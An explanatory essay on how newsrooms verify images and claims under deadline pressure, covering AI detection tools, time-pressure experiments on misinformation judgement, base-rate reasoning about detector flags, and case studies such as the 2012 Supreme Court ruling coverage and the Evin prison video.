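# Human verification under time pressure, and what it teaches about overseeing AI-assisted fact-checking

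## How news images and claims are checked, and where AI tools come in

News verification means checking, before publication, whether a picture, video or statement is what somebody claims it is. This work is done by newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and open-source investigators, who establish facts from publicly available images, maps, posts and records. Visual verification became a specialism around the Arab Spring of 2011, when large amounts of phone footage came from places that had become too dangerous for reporters. For years the usual problem was a real video with a false caption or a misleading edit. Melissa Goldin, a verification editor at the Associated Press (AP), says in the Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that she now has to ask first whether the video is real at all.

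AP is a news agency. It gathers reports, photographs and video and supplies them to its clients, other news organisations that publish them as part of their own output. Another agency, Reuters (2026), has about 2,600 journalists in some 200 locations. Its visual verification team sorts through hundreds of photos and videos from the public each day and may publish a dozen. An agency's decision affects what many other organisations publish, because its clients seldom repeat its checks. The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a 2014 study of how newsrooms use footage shot by the public, found that most newsrooms ran no additional checks on what the agencies sent them.

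### Two questions about one file

The checker, who decides whether material may run, has to both authenticate and verify a file. Authentication means finding out where the file came from and whether anyone generated or altered it. Verification means finding out whether the content shows or says what someone claims it does. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains the difference with a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator may be able to show that the photograph is genuine without establishing whether the remnant came from an Iranian missile or whether it fell on the school on the day in question. Journalists at the New York Times had to ask experts where the remnant came from.

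People can attach a false claim to authentic footage, as when they repost a video of an old protest as today's news. A claim can also be true when the footage is not fully authentic. The official account of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* recounts that the Spanish fact-checking team VerificaRTVE found that the image was real and that AI had generated the voice. The clip therefore counts as synthetic media, which means images, audio or video that AI has made wholly or in part. A newsroom could still truthfully report that Netanyahu's account had published the message.

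Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools and trains journalists, thinks files that mix real and altered content are the hardest to spot. In CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* he describes an atrocity photograph that is 99 percent real. Someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform, the detail viewers would identify the culprit by.

### From upload to publication

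Suppose a bystander films an explosion and posts the clip, and other accounts copy it within minutes. A reporter on the newsdesk, or a member of the verification team if the newsroom has one, finds one of the copies and first saves it, because posts disappear. Platforms also compress files and strip out the metadata, the details of time, place and device that a camera records in a file. In a 2026 guide republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Alex Mahadevan therefore tells reporters to download the original file where they can rather than rely on a screen recording.

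Then the reporter looks for the first person to post the clip, often with a reverse image search. The reporter submits a still frame, and a search engine returns other places where it appears online. If the frame turns up in a post from two years ago, the clip can't show today's explosion, and the reporter can stop checking.

If nothing older turns up, the reporter tries to establish the place and time by comparing the scene with satellite and street-level images, weather reports and the direction of the shadows. This can establish more than whether the caption is accurate. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, in southern Iran, and two videos appeared online within about half an hour of each other. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne describes how he worked out where each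 video came from. He could then confirm that the same first wave of attacks had struck both the school and the base, which already suggested who might be responsible.

Meanwhile, someone has to contact the person who posted the clip and ask whether they filmed it themselves, where they were standing, and whether they can send the original file. In *Verification*, a guide for the journalism non-profit First Draft, Bell recommends checking source and content separately and warns against running anything on a single source. David Michael Lamb, of the visual verification team at the Canadian broadcaster CBC, told the Review of Journalism that his team relies on this step more and more because the visual signs of AI keep disappearing.

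A second source has to be independent of the first, such as another witness filming from across the street, an agency's local bureau or a weapons specialist. Ten reposts of one clip still count as one source. When federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis in early 2026, journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune used the sound of the gunshots to line up bystanders' videos, so they could check each angle against the others.

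The last step is an editor's decision, which is often to wait. The Star Tribune team could recognise one officer by his haircut in several clips but lost sight of him for a few frames between them, so they did not report that he had left the scene. CBC held back a video that supposedly showed North Korean soldiers in Russian uniforms. The team thought it was probably true, but the picture was poor and the whole clip was filmed inside a nondescript building, with nothing to identify the location.

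In practice, the division of labour is looser than this sequence suggests. *Supporting the Use of User Generated Content in Journalistic Practice* (Tolmie, Rouncefield and colleagues, 2017) describes two weeks of observing 15 journalists at a Swiss online news organisation in 2014. Reporters checked details while choosing a story and again while writing it. A second journalist, the sub-editor, read the text and rechecked particular facts and figures. Editors asked for more evidence before publication and sometimes reviewed a story again afterwards. Larger organisations add specialists. CBC has a core team of six to eight people, who also train their colleagues.

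A visual check can take a few minutes or several hours. When there are only minutes, the steps most likely to be skipped are those that depend on somebody else. The Tow Center researchers read the messages that journalists send to uploaders straight after a breaking event, and found that journalists ask for permission to use a picture without asking whether the uploader took it. For most breaking news, newsrooms also ask reporters to fact-check their own work instead of giving it to a second reader, according to Schellmann and colleagues. The checks that remain are those one person can do alone at a desk, such as running a file through an AI tool.

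### What the AI tools read

Newsrooms use several quite different things under the name of AI verification, and it helps to sort them by what they take as evidence.

The most familiar AI tools are classifiers. A developer trains software on many genuine and many synthetic files until it picks up statistical traces, possibly invisible to a person, that tend to separate them. Given a new file, the classifier returns a score that estimates whether the file is synthetic. Such software is called a detector, and its report that a file is probably synthetic is called a flag. Reuters scans every photo and video with several detectors and acknowledges that the results are sometimes inconclusive. Reporters told Schellmann and colleagues that a 70% confidence rating is of little help when they must either publish a picture or not, and that they often cannot explain where the number came from.

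Watermark readers look for a signal deliberately placed in a file. Google's image generator embeds an invisible pattern called SynthID, which Google's Gemini app can detect. Finding the pattern is strong evidence of AI use, but its absence means little because other generators use visible marks that are often easy to remove, as PBS's *Tripped up by misinformation* notes. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support that went viral in July 2026. Detection tools caught it by its watermark. A few days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability of AI use, but none could prove it was real.

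A provenance record documents a file's history. Under the main open standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches data about how the file was made and edited, then signs the data cryptographically so that later tampering breaks the signature. The record helps only if it is still attached when the file reaches the checker, and social media platforms often strip it out. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, stress that a valid record does not prove that the content is true; a reader still has to decide whether to trust whoever signed it.

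Chatbots are unusual because a user can ask one "is this real?" and get a fluent answer without knowing what it is based on. Gemini may have found a SynthID watermark, which gives its answer a definite basis, but the answer could equally be a guess from the look of the image or from text about similar events. Grok, the chatbot on X, made a verification error after the Minab strike when it wrongly linked genuine footage of the school to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, DW reported.

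The remaining kind of assistant searches for articles, documents or earlier fact-checks that bear on a written claim and summarises what it finds. *The Authenticity Challenge* (2026), an essay on generative AI in journalism, observes that AI fact-checking concentrates more on text than on pictures, and lists poor training data and missing real-time information among its weaknesses. The lack of real-time information matters most in breaking news, when there may be nothing reliable to retrieve yet. An earlier related tool, the dashboard that Tolmie and colleagues tested, gave rumours on Twitter a veracity score. Its algorithms were trained on threads in which annotators had marked who agreed with a post and who disputed it, so the score drew partly on other users' reactions.

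Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) advises treating all such tools as parts of a workflow, not as judges of what is "real" or "fake".

### Four outcomes and two kinds of harm

For a detector that either flags a file or lets it pass, there are four possibilities.

| | Detector flags the file | Detector does not flag the file |
|---|---|---|
| **File is synthetic** | Correct flag | Miss |
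| **File is genuine** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Developers often sum these up as accuracy, the share of all files that the detector gets right. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out that this number gives equal weight to all four outcomes, although some mistakes do more harm than others. Two detectors that each get 90 out of 100 files right have the same accuracy, even if one misses ten fakes and the other flags ten genuine pictures. A newsroom that relied on the first would risk publishing fakes, while one that relied on the second would risk rejecting genuine pictures.

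If nobody catches a miss, the newsroom may publish a fake. CBC had to issue corrections in October 2025 after it broadcast AI-generated aerial "footage" of Hurricane Melissa. An uncaught false alarm may lead the newsroom to drop a true picture or, worse, tell its audience that the picture is fake. This harm is harder to see because readers rarely learn about the genuine video that an editor turned down, whereas a published fake tends to attract complaints and then a correction. Somebody may also cause a false alarm deliberately. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material appear synthetic.

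Nor does a correct result finish the job. A detector that passes the old protest video is right, and the caption is still false.

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone facing authentic evidence can benefit by calling it fake, an effect the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. According to Democracy Now!, President Trump claimed that evidence of the Minab school strike might be AI-generated. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on the International Criminal Court, argues that raising the possibility of fakery can have procedural value for the defence, even if it ultimately convinces no one.

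Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested experimentally how voters react when politicians respond to a true scandal by calling it misinformation. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the false denial preserved more support than an apology or silence among voters of different parties, but it worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. The protection that video gave may have weakened, because video generators have improved a great deal since the study appeared in 2024. If a newsroom's own detector wrongly flagged real footage as fake, a politician could use that result to support a false denial.

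Newsrooms deal with these risks by leaving the decision to a person. At Reuters, journalists make the final judgement after the scans. But the final decision is only part of editorial authority, which *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) defines as the right to decide, responsibility for the outcome, and epistemic warrant, a recognised claim to know. A checker who simply follows a detector keeps the right and the responsibility, but the knowledge comes from the software. To overrule a wrong result, the checker needs evidence the software did not have, such as a conversation with the person who filmed the clip or a second angle on the same street, and a deadline leaves no time to get it.

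## What deadline pressure does to judgement

A deadline can make it harder for a checker to tell true items from false ones, and it can change how much evidence the checker wants before accepting an item. Either effect may let more false items into print, but they call for different remedies. An editor can tell a lenient checker to be stricter, but that doesn't help much if the checker can no longer tell which items are false.

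Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Suppose each item gives the checker an impression of how likely it is to be true. True items seem likelier on average, but the impressions overlap a lot, since some true stories sound absurd and some fakes look ordinary. The checker accepts any item that seems likely enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity is the average distance between the impressions of true and false items, and response bias is how high the threshold is.

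Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas. If H is the share of true items that somebody accepts and F is the share of false items that the same person accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity is d′, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. Response bias is c, which is positive for a strict bar and negative for a lenient one. (Psychologists who study fake news call F the false-alarm rate. With detectors the term means the opposite mistake.)

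Here is an invented checker who sees 100 true and 100 false items, first with plenty of time and then in a hurry.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hurried, sensitivity falls | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hurried, bar drops | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Hurried, bar rises | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The checker lets through 31 fakes whether sensitivity has fallen or the bar has dropped. If the bar has dropped, raising it again restores the original 84 true items and 16 fakes. But if sensitivity has fallen, the checker can get back to 16 fakes only by rejecting half of the true items. Accepting more of those without letting through more fakes requires better evidence or more time to think about it.

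### Experiments against the clock

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, measured the two effects separately. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. About half of the participants had six seconds to judge each headline, and the rest had no time limit. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it, or roughly one extra mistake per person over the whole set. Estimated sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Response bias hardly changed, with both groups leaning towards calling headlines false to about the same degree.

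Three percentage points is a small loss, but the time pressure was also mild. In a pilot with no time limit, people typically took 6.9 seconds to answer, so the deadline shortened that by only about a second.

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked just over 1,000 people to judge news headlines. One group judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to keep a pattern of five dots in memory. The second time, they had no time limit and no dots, and could change their answer. A comparison group answered once, without constraints. When the first group had time to reconsider, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. This happened whether or not a headline suited their politics, which is evidence against the theory that people use extra thinking time mainly to defend their own side.

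People who accept more false headlines in a hurry, but no fewer true ones, have lost sensitivity and become more lenient, which is not quite what Sultan and colleagues found. If the invented checker accepted 31 fakes instead of 16, and still accepted 84 true items, d′ would fall to 1.5 and c to about −0.25.

The dots make the result harder to interpret, because the first answers were both rushed and distracted. Puebla and colleagues tested distraction without a deadline. They had 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all students, judge Covid-19 headlines, half of them while remembering a five-digit number. Remembering the number made people slower but no worse at the task (d′ was 2.76 with it and 2.78 without). That would fit the idea that lack of time harms judgement, since these participants could make up for the distraction by taking longer. But the headlines were also easy. People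 wrongly accepted only about 9% of the false ones, which left little room to detect any effect.

The most lifelike test so far comes from *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026). For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three news items a day on their phones, moments after the BBC or the German news service Tagesschau had published them. Some saw the original text, and others saw a paraphrase or a false version, both written by GPT-4. In half the conditions the item disappeared after seven seconds, but participants could take as long as they wanted to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The time limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points and left those of true items about the same.

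Without the limit, the text stayed on the screen beside the questions. Students with the limit had less time to read and also couldn't look at the text again, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The combination is realistic, though, because someone who has to decide about a video after one viewing is in much the same position.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with pictures in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. More than 50,000 people judged a mix of 450 AI-generated images and 149 real photographs. The researchers randomly varied how long the images stayed on screen.

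| Viewing time | AI images correctly identified | AI images that most people took for real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, then levelled off. After that, extra time helped people only with the fakes. It helped most with mistakes in how an object would work, such as slack strings on a tennis racket, because such details are often away from the main subject. On one image, accuracy rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty.

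Viewers with unlimited time did no better than those with twenty seconds. The images came from 2024 generators, and newer generators leave fewer errors to find, so studying an image probably helps a checker less now. A checker who still has doubts after twenty seconds needs evidence from outside the image.

### From lay readers to professionals

All of these experiments tested students or members of the public, under conditions unlike a newsroom's. Participants judged a headline or picture by itself, so a time limit took away only a few seconds of thought, whereas a newsroom deadline removes whole steps of the check. In most of the experiments, at least a third of the items were false. Sultan and colleagues point out that the share is much smaller in real news, and that a different mixture might produce a different response bias. Participants also had no answer from an AI tool to rely on,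 and having one may change how haste affects judgement.

Participants in these studies gained nothing by answering first. Sultan and colleagues paid five pence for a correct answer, whether it took three seconds or five. Journalists do gain from speed, so they have an incentive, absent from the experiments, to accept claims on weaker evidence. The finding that time pressure didn't change participants' standard for accepting a claim should therefore not reassure editors much.

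The loss of sensitivity is more likely to carry over, and skill may not prevent it. Participants who did well on a short test of reflective thinking, with trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer, were better at judging headlines with or without the six-second limit. But the limit seems to have impaired their judgement about as much as everyone else's. In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, reflective people had a larger advantage in their second, unhurried answers. If professionals resemble reflective people, a deadline takes away part of their advantage over the public.

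### The Supreme Court ruling of 28 June 2012

Professional journalists made a famous mistake in their haste to report the US Supreme Court's ruling on President Obama's health-care law. SCOTUSblog's *We’re getting wildly differing assessments* reconstructs that morning from interviews, emails and broadcast recordings. Tom Goldstein, who wrote it, led the legal site's live coverage, so he is writing partly about competitors.

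The main issue was the individual mandate, the requirement to have health insurance. The government had defended it mostly under Congress's power to regulate commerce, with the power to tax as an alternative. Commentators had spent months debating the commerce argument.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:06:40 | The Chief Justice begins to announce the ruling, and court staff hand reporters printed copies |
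| About 10:07:20 | The CNN and Fox producers read, near the bottom of page 2 of the summary, that the commerce power does not support the mandate |
| 10:07:32 | Bloomberg reports that the Court has upheld the law |
| 10:07:39 | Fox puts up a banner calling the mandate unconstitutional |
| 10:07:44 | CNN puts up a banner announcing that the Court has killed the mandate |
| 10:09:02 | A Fox anchor tells viewers that there is conflicting information |
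| 10:11:03 | CNN takes down its banner |
| 10:19 | CNN publishes a correction |

Both producers understood the sentence on page 2 and drew the wrong conclusion from it. CNN's control room asked its producer whether it could go with the story, and after a pause he said yes. Fox's producer, asked to confirm, answered "100%". The explanation that the Court had upheld the mandate as a tax was on page 3 of the summary. CNN's producer reached it a couple of seconds after saying yes and said "Wait, wait" into both phones. By then CNN's correspondent was putting down her phone to go on air, and its web and social media staff, who were listening to the same call, were sending alerts without qualification. Each network's executives could also see the other's banner, which seemed to confirm their own.

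Inexperience did not cause these errors. CNN had its established Supreme Court team there, and Fox had flown in a producer who used to cover the Court. A lawyer who had worked on the challengers' side received a copy of the ruling at 10:08:07 and declared the mandate invalid 25 seconds later. He kept reading and took it back 12 seconds after that.

The producers had the complete, authentic document, but they stopped reading at the first passage that seemed to settle the case. That passage seemed decisive because everyone had expected the case to be decided on the Commerce Clause. Fox's producer needed to read the next page, and a stricter standard of certainty might not have made him do so, since he was already certain.

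They could have read the opinion and still published first. Two Bloomberg reporters went through it together, turned the page, and published seven seconds before Fox's banner appeared. Goldstein's team took about a minute longer. He had warned them the day before that the Court might reject one argument and accept another, and they had agreed to publish nothing until he approved it. NPR's news division and the New York Times waited until they knew more.

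Goldstein also questions the urgency. The ruling mattered immediately to share traders, but the mandate would not take effect until 2014. Most viewers would have lost nothing by hearing about it two minutes later.

### When waiting is worth it

An editor can compare the expected loss from publishing now with that from checking first. Suppose a clip has a 10% chance of being fake, a ten-minute check would catch 80% of fakes, and the delay causes 10 units of loss, however the newsroom measures it. If publishing a fake causes a loss of 50 units, publishing now has an expected loss of 5 (10% of 50). Checking first has an expected loss of 11, made up of 10 from the delay and 1 from the 2% chance that the clip is fake and the check misses it. The newsroom should publish now. If publishing a fake causes a loss of 200 units, the expected loss is 20 for publishing now and 14 for checking first, so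 the newsroom should check first.

Checking is worthwhile when the loss from delay is smaller than the chance of a fake, times the share of fakes that the check catches, times the loss from publishing one. With these numbers the break-even point is 125 units, though small changes to them can reverse the result.

| | Publish now | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| A fake costs 50 | 5 | 11 |
| A fake costs 200 | 20 | 14 |
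| A fake costs 200, but the check catches only 40% | 20 | 22 |
| A fake costs 200, but the delay costs 20 | 20 | 24 |

In this calculation, a check that catches only 40% of fakes isn't worth a ten-minute wait. Haste makes checks worse, so a newsroom that hurries them may correctly conclude that they aren't worth waiting for. The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects a genuine clip. If it sometimes does, waiting is a little less worthwhile.

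The newsroom bears most of the loss from delay, but a mistake may also hurt people unconnected to it. Pant and Trombetta (2025), in *The newsroom dilemma*, recall that in 2013 the New York Post linked two innocent people, one of them aged 16, to the Boston Marathon bombing on its front page. In 2008 Bloomberg wrongly reported that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy, and the share price fell by 75% before the correction. If a false story does 50 units of harm to a newsroom and another 150 to everyone else, a newsroom that counts only its own loss will publish at once when it ought to wait.

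Competition raises the cost of delay, since a rival may get the story out in those ten minutes. In the example, doubling the cost of delay to 20 makes the careful newsroom publish immediately. But Pant and Trombetta argue that competition can also make outlets more willing to wait. In their economic model, two outlets each have an early, unreliable version of a story. Either can publish it immediately, but only a good outlet can instead pay for research that reveals the truth. The first to publish earns a bonus for the scoop. Readers can't see how much work went into a story, but they can see which outlet published first, a comparison they couldn't make with a single outlet. Publishing second therefore becomes a sign that an outlet may have been checking.

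Competition makes outlets publish sooner when a scoop is worth a lot, and research more when it is worth little. Pant and Trombetta expect accuracy to suffer most in breaking news, such as reports of terrorist attacks, where checkers already have the least time.

In the model, better early information can also leave readers worse off. If a quick story is usually right, readers give an outlet less credit for checking, so the outlet has less reason to check. The model was designed with the internet in mind, but a fast AI tool that improved first impressions might have the same effect.

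This theoretical result depends on readers noticing who published first, and people who see a clip in a social media feed often won't. Pant and Trombetta acknowledge that in a 2023 model by Shahanaghi, built on different assumptions, competition makes misreporting worse.

### The Evin prison video

On 23 June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution PRISONBREAK* investigates a network of more than 50 inauthentic accounts on X and reconstructs what they posted that day. It cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18, Tehran time.

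At 11:52 one of the accounts mentioned an explosion at the prison. At 12:05, when the real strikes may still have been under way, another posted a six-second black-and-white clip that looked like security-camera footage of the prison gate blowing up. The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath that Citizen Lab could find on X appeared about a minute after that clip. At 12:36, after the bombing had ended, the network began telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.

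Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared the clip on his own account. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it in their reporting and later removed it, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The New York Times told readers that the clip appeared to have been "digitally manipulated".

The clip was probably made with AI from an old photograph. DW compared it with a 2023 picture of the gate and found the same missing tiles and bare shrubs, but the real shrubs were in leaf in June. Taouk and Hair (2025), of the Australian broadcaster ABC, noticed that the straight lines of a door wobble after the explosion and that the camera label is in English. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* adds that the sign above the door is wrong.

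These clues are easy to see once somebody has pointed them out, but the clip was very hard to judge in the first hour because it was fake footage of a real event. A checker who asked whether Israel had attacked the prison would have found that it had. A checker who compared the gate with street-level images would have found a match, because whoever made the clip seems to have started from a photograph of that gate. Both findings were correct, but neither showed that a camera had recorded the explosion in the clip. Under pressure, it is easy to treat evidence that an event happened as evidence that the footage is authentic.

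Other routine checks were weaker than usual. A search for older copies of the video would have found none, since it was new. DW notes that the poor quality and the change to black and white made it harder to find the photograph it was based on. Saar's post was weak confirmation, because he was a minister in the government that had carried out the attack and had not said where the clip came from. Citizen Lab thinks the network was most likely run by an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. If that is right, the minister and the anonymous account were not independent sources.

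Ten more minutes would perhaps not have helped much. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the clip and still spoke of doubts about its authenticity a day later. By the calculation above, a short check that was unlikely to succeed would hardly have justified the delay.

But a newsroom could have reported the strike at once and left the clip out until somebody had established where it came from. Israeli officials confirmed the attack the same day, and Taouk and Hair were able to verify the location of other videos that showed smoke around the prison. Holding back the clip would only have left the story without a dramatic picture.

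Using the clip also put the true report at risk, because exposing the footage could make people doubt that the bombing happened. Taouk and Hair took care to say they were not suggesting there had been no strike.

Farid also co-founded GetReal, which makes deepfake detection tools, but he told ABC that the video's quality was too poor for the company's models to analyse properly. His team's case against the clip rested largely on the 2023 photograph and the bare branches.

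## What a detector's result does and does not show

GetReal's models returned no answer on the Evin clip, but a detector usually returns one, and the checker has to decide how much weight to give it. The right weight depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and on the base rate, which is the share of synthetic files among those the newsroom is checking.

### The same flag under two base rates

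A hypothetical detector flags 90% of synthetic clips and passes 90% of genuine ones. A newsroom runs 1,000 clips through it, and 50 of them are synthetic. It flags 45 of the 50 but also 95 of the 950 genuine clips, so only 45 of its 140 flags are correct. A second newsroom uses the detector only on clips that someone already suspects, and half of its 1,000 clips are synthetic.

| | 50 fakes in 1,000 | 500 fakes in 1,000 |
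|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 95 | 50 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | **32%** | **90%** |
| Fakes passed | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine clips passed | 855 | 450 |
| **Share of passed clips that are fake** | **0.6%** | **10%** |

A flagged clip is probably real in the first newsroom and probably fake in the second. A pass is reassuring in the first newsroom, but in the second, one in ten clips that pass is fake.

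Bayes' rule gives the general result. If b is the base rate, h the share of fakes that the detector flags, and f the share of genuine files that it flags, then

P(fake | flag) = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a file is synthetic by h/f, which for this detector is 90/10, or 9. In the first newsroom the odds start at 1 to 19, so a flag raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which here is 1/9.

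A checker has to estimate the base rate from other knowledge, such as who sent the file, because the detector can't supply it. The estimate should be much lower for a clip from a staff photographer than for one from an anonymous account that appeared last week. A newsroom that scans every incoming picture, as Reuters does, is probably closer to the first column, so most of its flags may be false alarms even with a good detector.

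### Tests on pictures from real circulation

The detector in the example is better than most real ones. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 images that AI had made or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The AI images came from news sites, fact-checks and social media posts, and reviewers confirmed each one from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph.

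Ten of the 24 detectors were classifiers that look only for visual traces. On average, they flagged 28% of the AI images and 12% of the genuine photographs. Six were AI models trained to detect fakes and explain their answers in words, and these flagged 39% and 18%. The other eight, general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, did best, with 52% and 6%, although Yu and colleagues ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low where possible.

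The first two columns below give the rates that Yu and colleagues measured for four of the detectors. The other three columns follow from Bayes' rule.

| | AI images flagged | Genuine photos flagged | Correct flags if 5% of files are fake | Correct flags if 50% are fake | Fakes among passed files if 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 60% | 1.6% | 67% | 97% | 29% |
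| B-Free (visual) | 36% | 3.1% | 38% | 92% | 40% |
| FakeVLM (trained to explain) | 67% | 50% | 7% | 57% | 40% |
| PGC (visual) | 16% | 15% | 5% | 52% | 50% |

Gemini had the best overall result. A flag from it is strong evidence that an image is fake, but it passed four fakes in ten, so a pass is only weak evidence that an image is genuine. FakeVLM flagged more fakes than any other detector, but it also flagged half of the genuine photographs. A checker would learn almost nothing from PGC's result.

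All ten visual detectors had done better on earlier test collections than on the new one. One that Yu and colleagues built averaged 95% on eight earlier collections, giving fakes and genuine images equal weight, but scored 61% on the new one, where guessing would give 50%. Results on the new collection may still overstate detectors' accuracy, because it can only include fakes that somebody has exposed.

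The best evidence on false alarms comes from *LAION-Mobile*, in which von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran published research detectors on 9,115 ordinary smartphone photographs. A detector outputs a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Von Stryk and Keuper set each threshold so that the detector misclassified the same proportion of fakes as of genuine images. The detector UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs when they set its threshold using fakes from an older type of generator, and 39.1% when they used recent fakes.

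The lower threshold was meant to catch modern fakes, but no threshold would have worked well. On the recent collection, none of the twelve detectors could flag more than 13.5% of the fakes while keeping false alarms to 5%. The detectors lacked sensitivity, in the sense used for hurried readers, and changing the threshold can't increase it.

Modern phones merge several exposures and clean them up with neural networks, which could lead detectors to mistake their photographs for AI images. Von Stryk and Keuper did not find this for most detectors. But almost none of their photographs came from phones released since 2021, which do more of this processing, so the result may not hold for the phones that bystanders now carry.

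Commercial products, which many newsrooms use, have had a similar record. Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier benchmark, consisted of fakes that people had shared on social media during 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it, and open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC. AUC measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine files. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so losing half reduces even an excellent detector to guessing. *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that the accuracy figures were markedly lower than the vendors' marketing claims. Developers have since updated their products, but the generators have changed too.

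### Where the mistakes come from

Developers can't train a detector on output from a generator that doesn't exist yet. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, says in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks new kinds of material. A newsroom therefore needs to know when a tool was last updated and what data the developer used.

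Platforms also compress and resize pictures before they reach the newsroom, which blurs the fine pixel patterns that many classifiers rely on. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) notes that detectors perform worse as people recompress, resize and reshare a file. The maker of a fake may already have altered the file in similar ways. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical last step in production, in which the maker blends edges, reduces noise and encodes the file again for a particular platform. This hides the obvious traces, though it can leave subtler ones, such as odd compression patterns.

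Screenshots add a border of buttons, captions and account names around the picture. Yu and colleagues tested visual detectors and general-purpose models on 126 AI images, both as posted and cropped to the picture alone. With cropping, the share that visual detectors flagged rose by 5 percentage points on average. The share that general-purpose models flagged fell by 13 points, because the border often contained evidence that the image was AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rejected a post about a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the researchers cropped out the watermark, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage.

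General-purpose models also use what they have learned about events. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign burning, partly because the sign had survived the fire, but this was verification reported as authentication. Similar reasoning would have suggested that the fake Evin clip was genuine, since Israel had bombed the prison. Such reasoning also depends on information that doesn't exist in the first minutes after an event. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have encountered the test images before, which a checker can't count on with a new clip.

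Partial edits are even harder to detect. Someone in China used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it to show that a fire hazard outside a shop was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. Yu and colleagues had 20 such pairs of original and edited photographs, and most detectors accepted both versions in 17 of them. Nearly everything in such an edited photograph is real, as in van Ess's example of the changed badge on a soldier's uniform.

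How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two detectors like the one in the first example both flag a clip, and their mistakes are independent, the odds that it is fake rise from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 32%. Real detectors are somewhere in between. At least three quarters of the 24 detectors passed the same 222 of the 600 AI images, so agreement among them that a file is genuine is weaker evidence than it looks, whether they belong to one newsroom or several. Yu and colleagues also combined detectors of different types in pairs, counting a flag from either as a flag. In 103 of 188 pairs, this did better than the single detector they compared it with. In the rest, extra false alarms cancelled or outweighed the gain.

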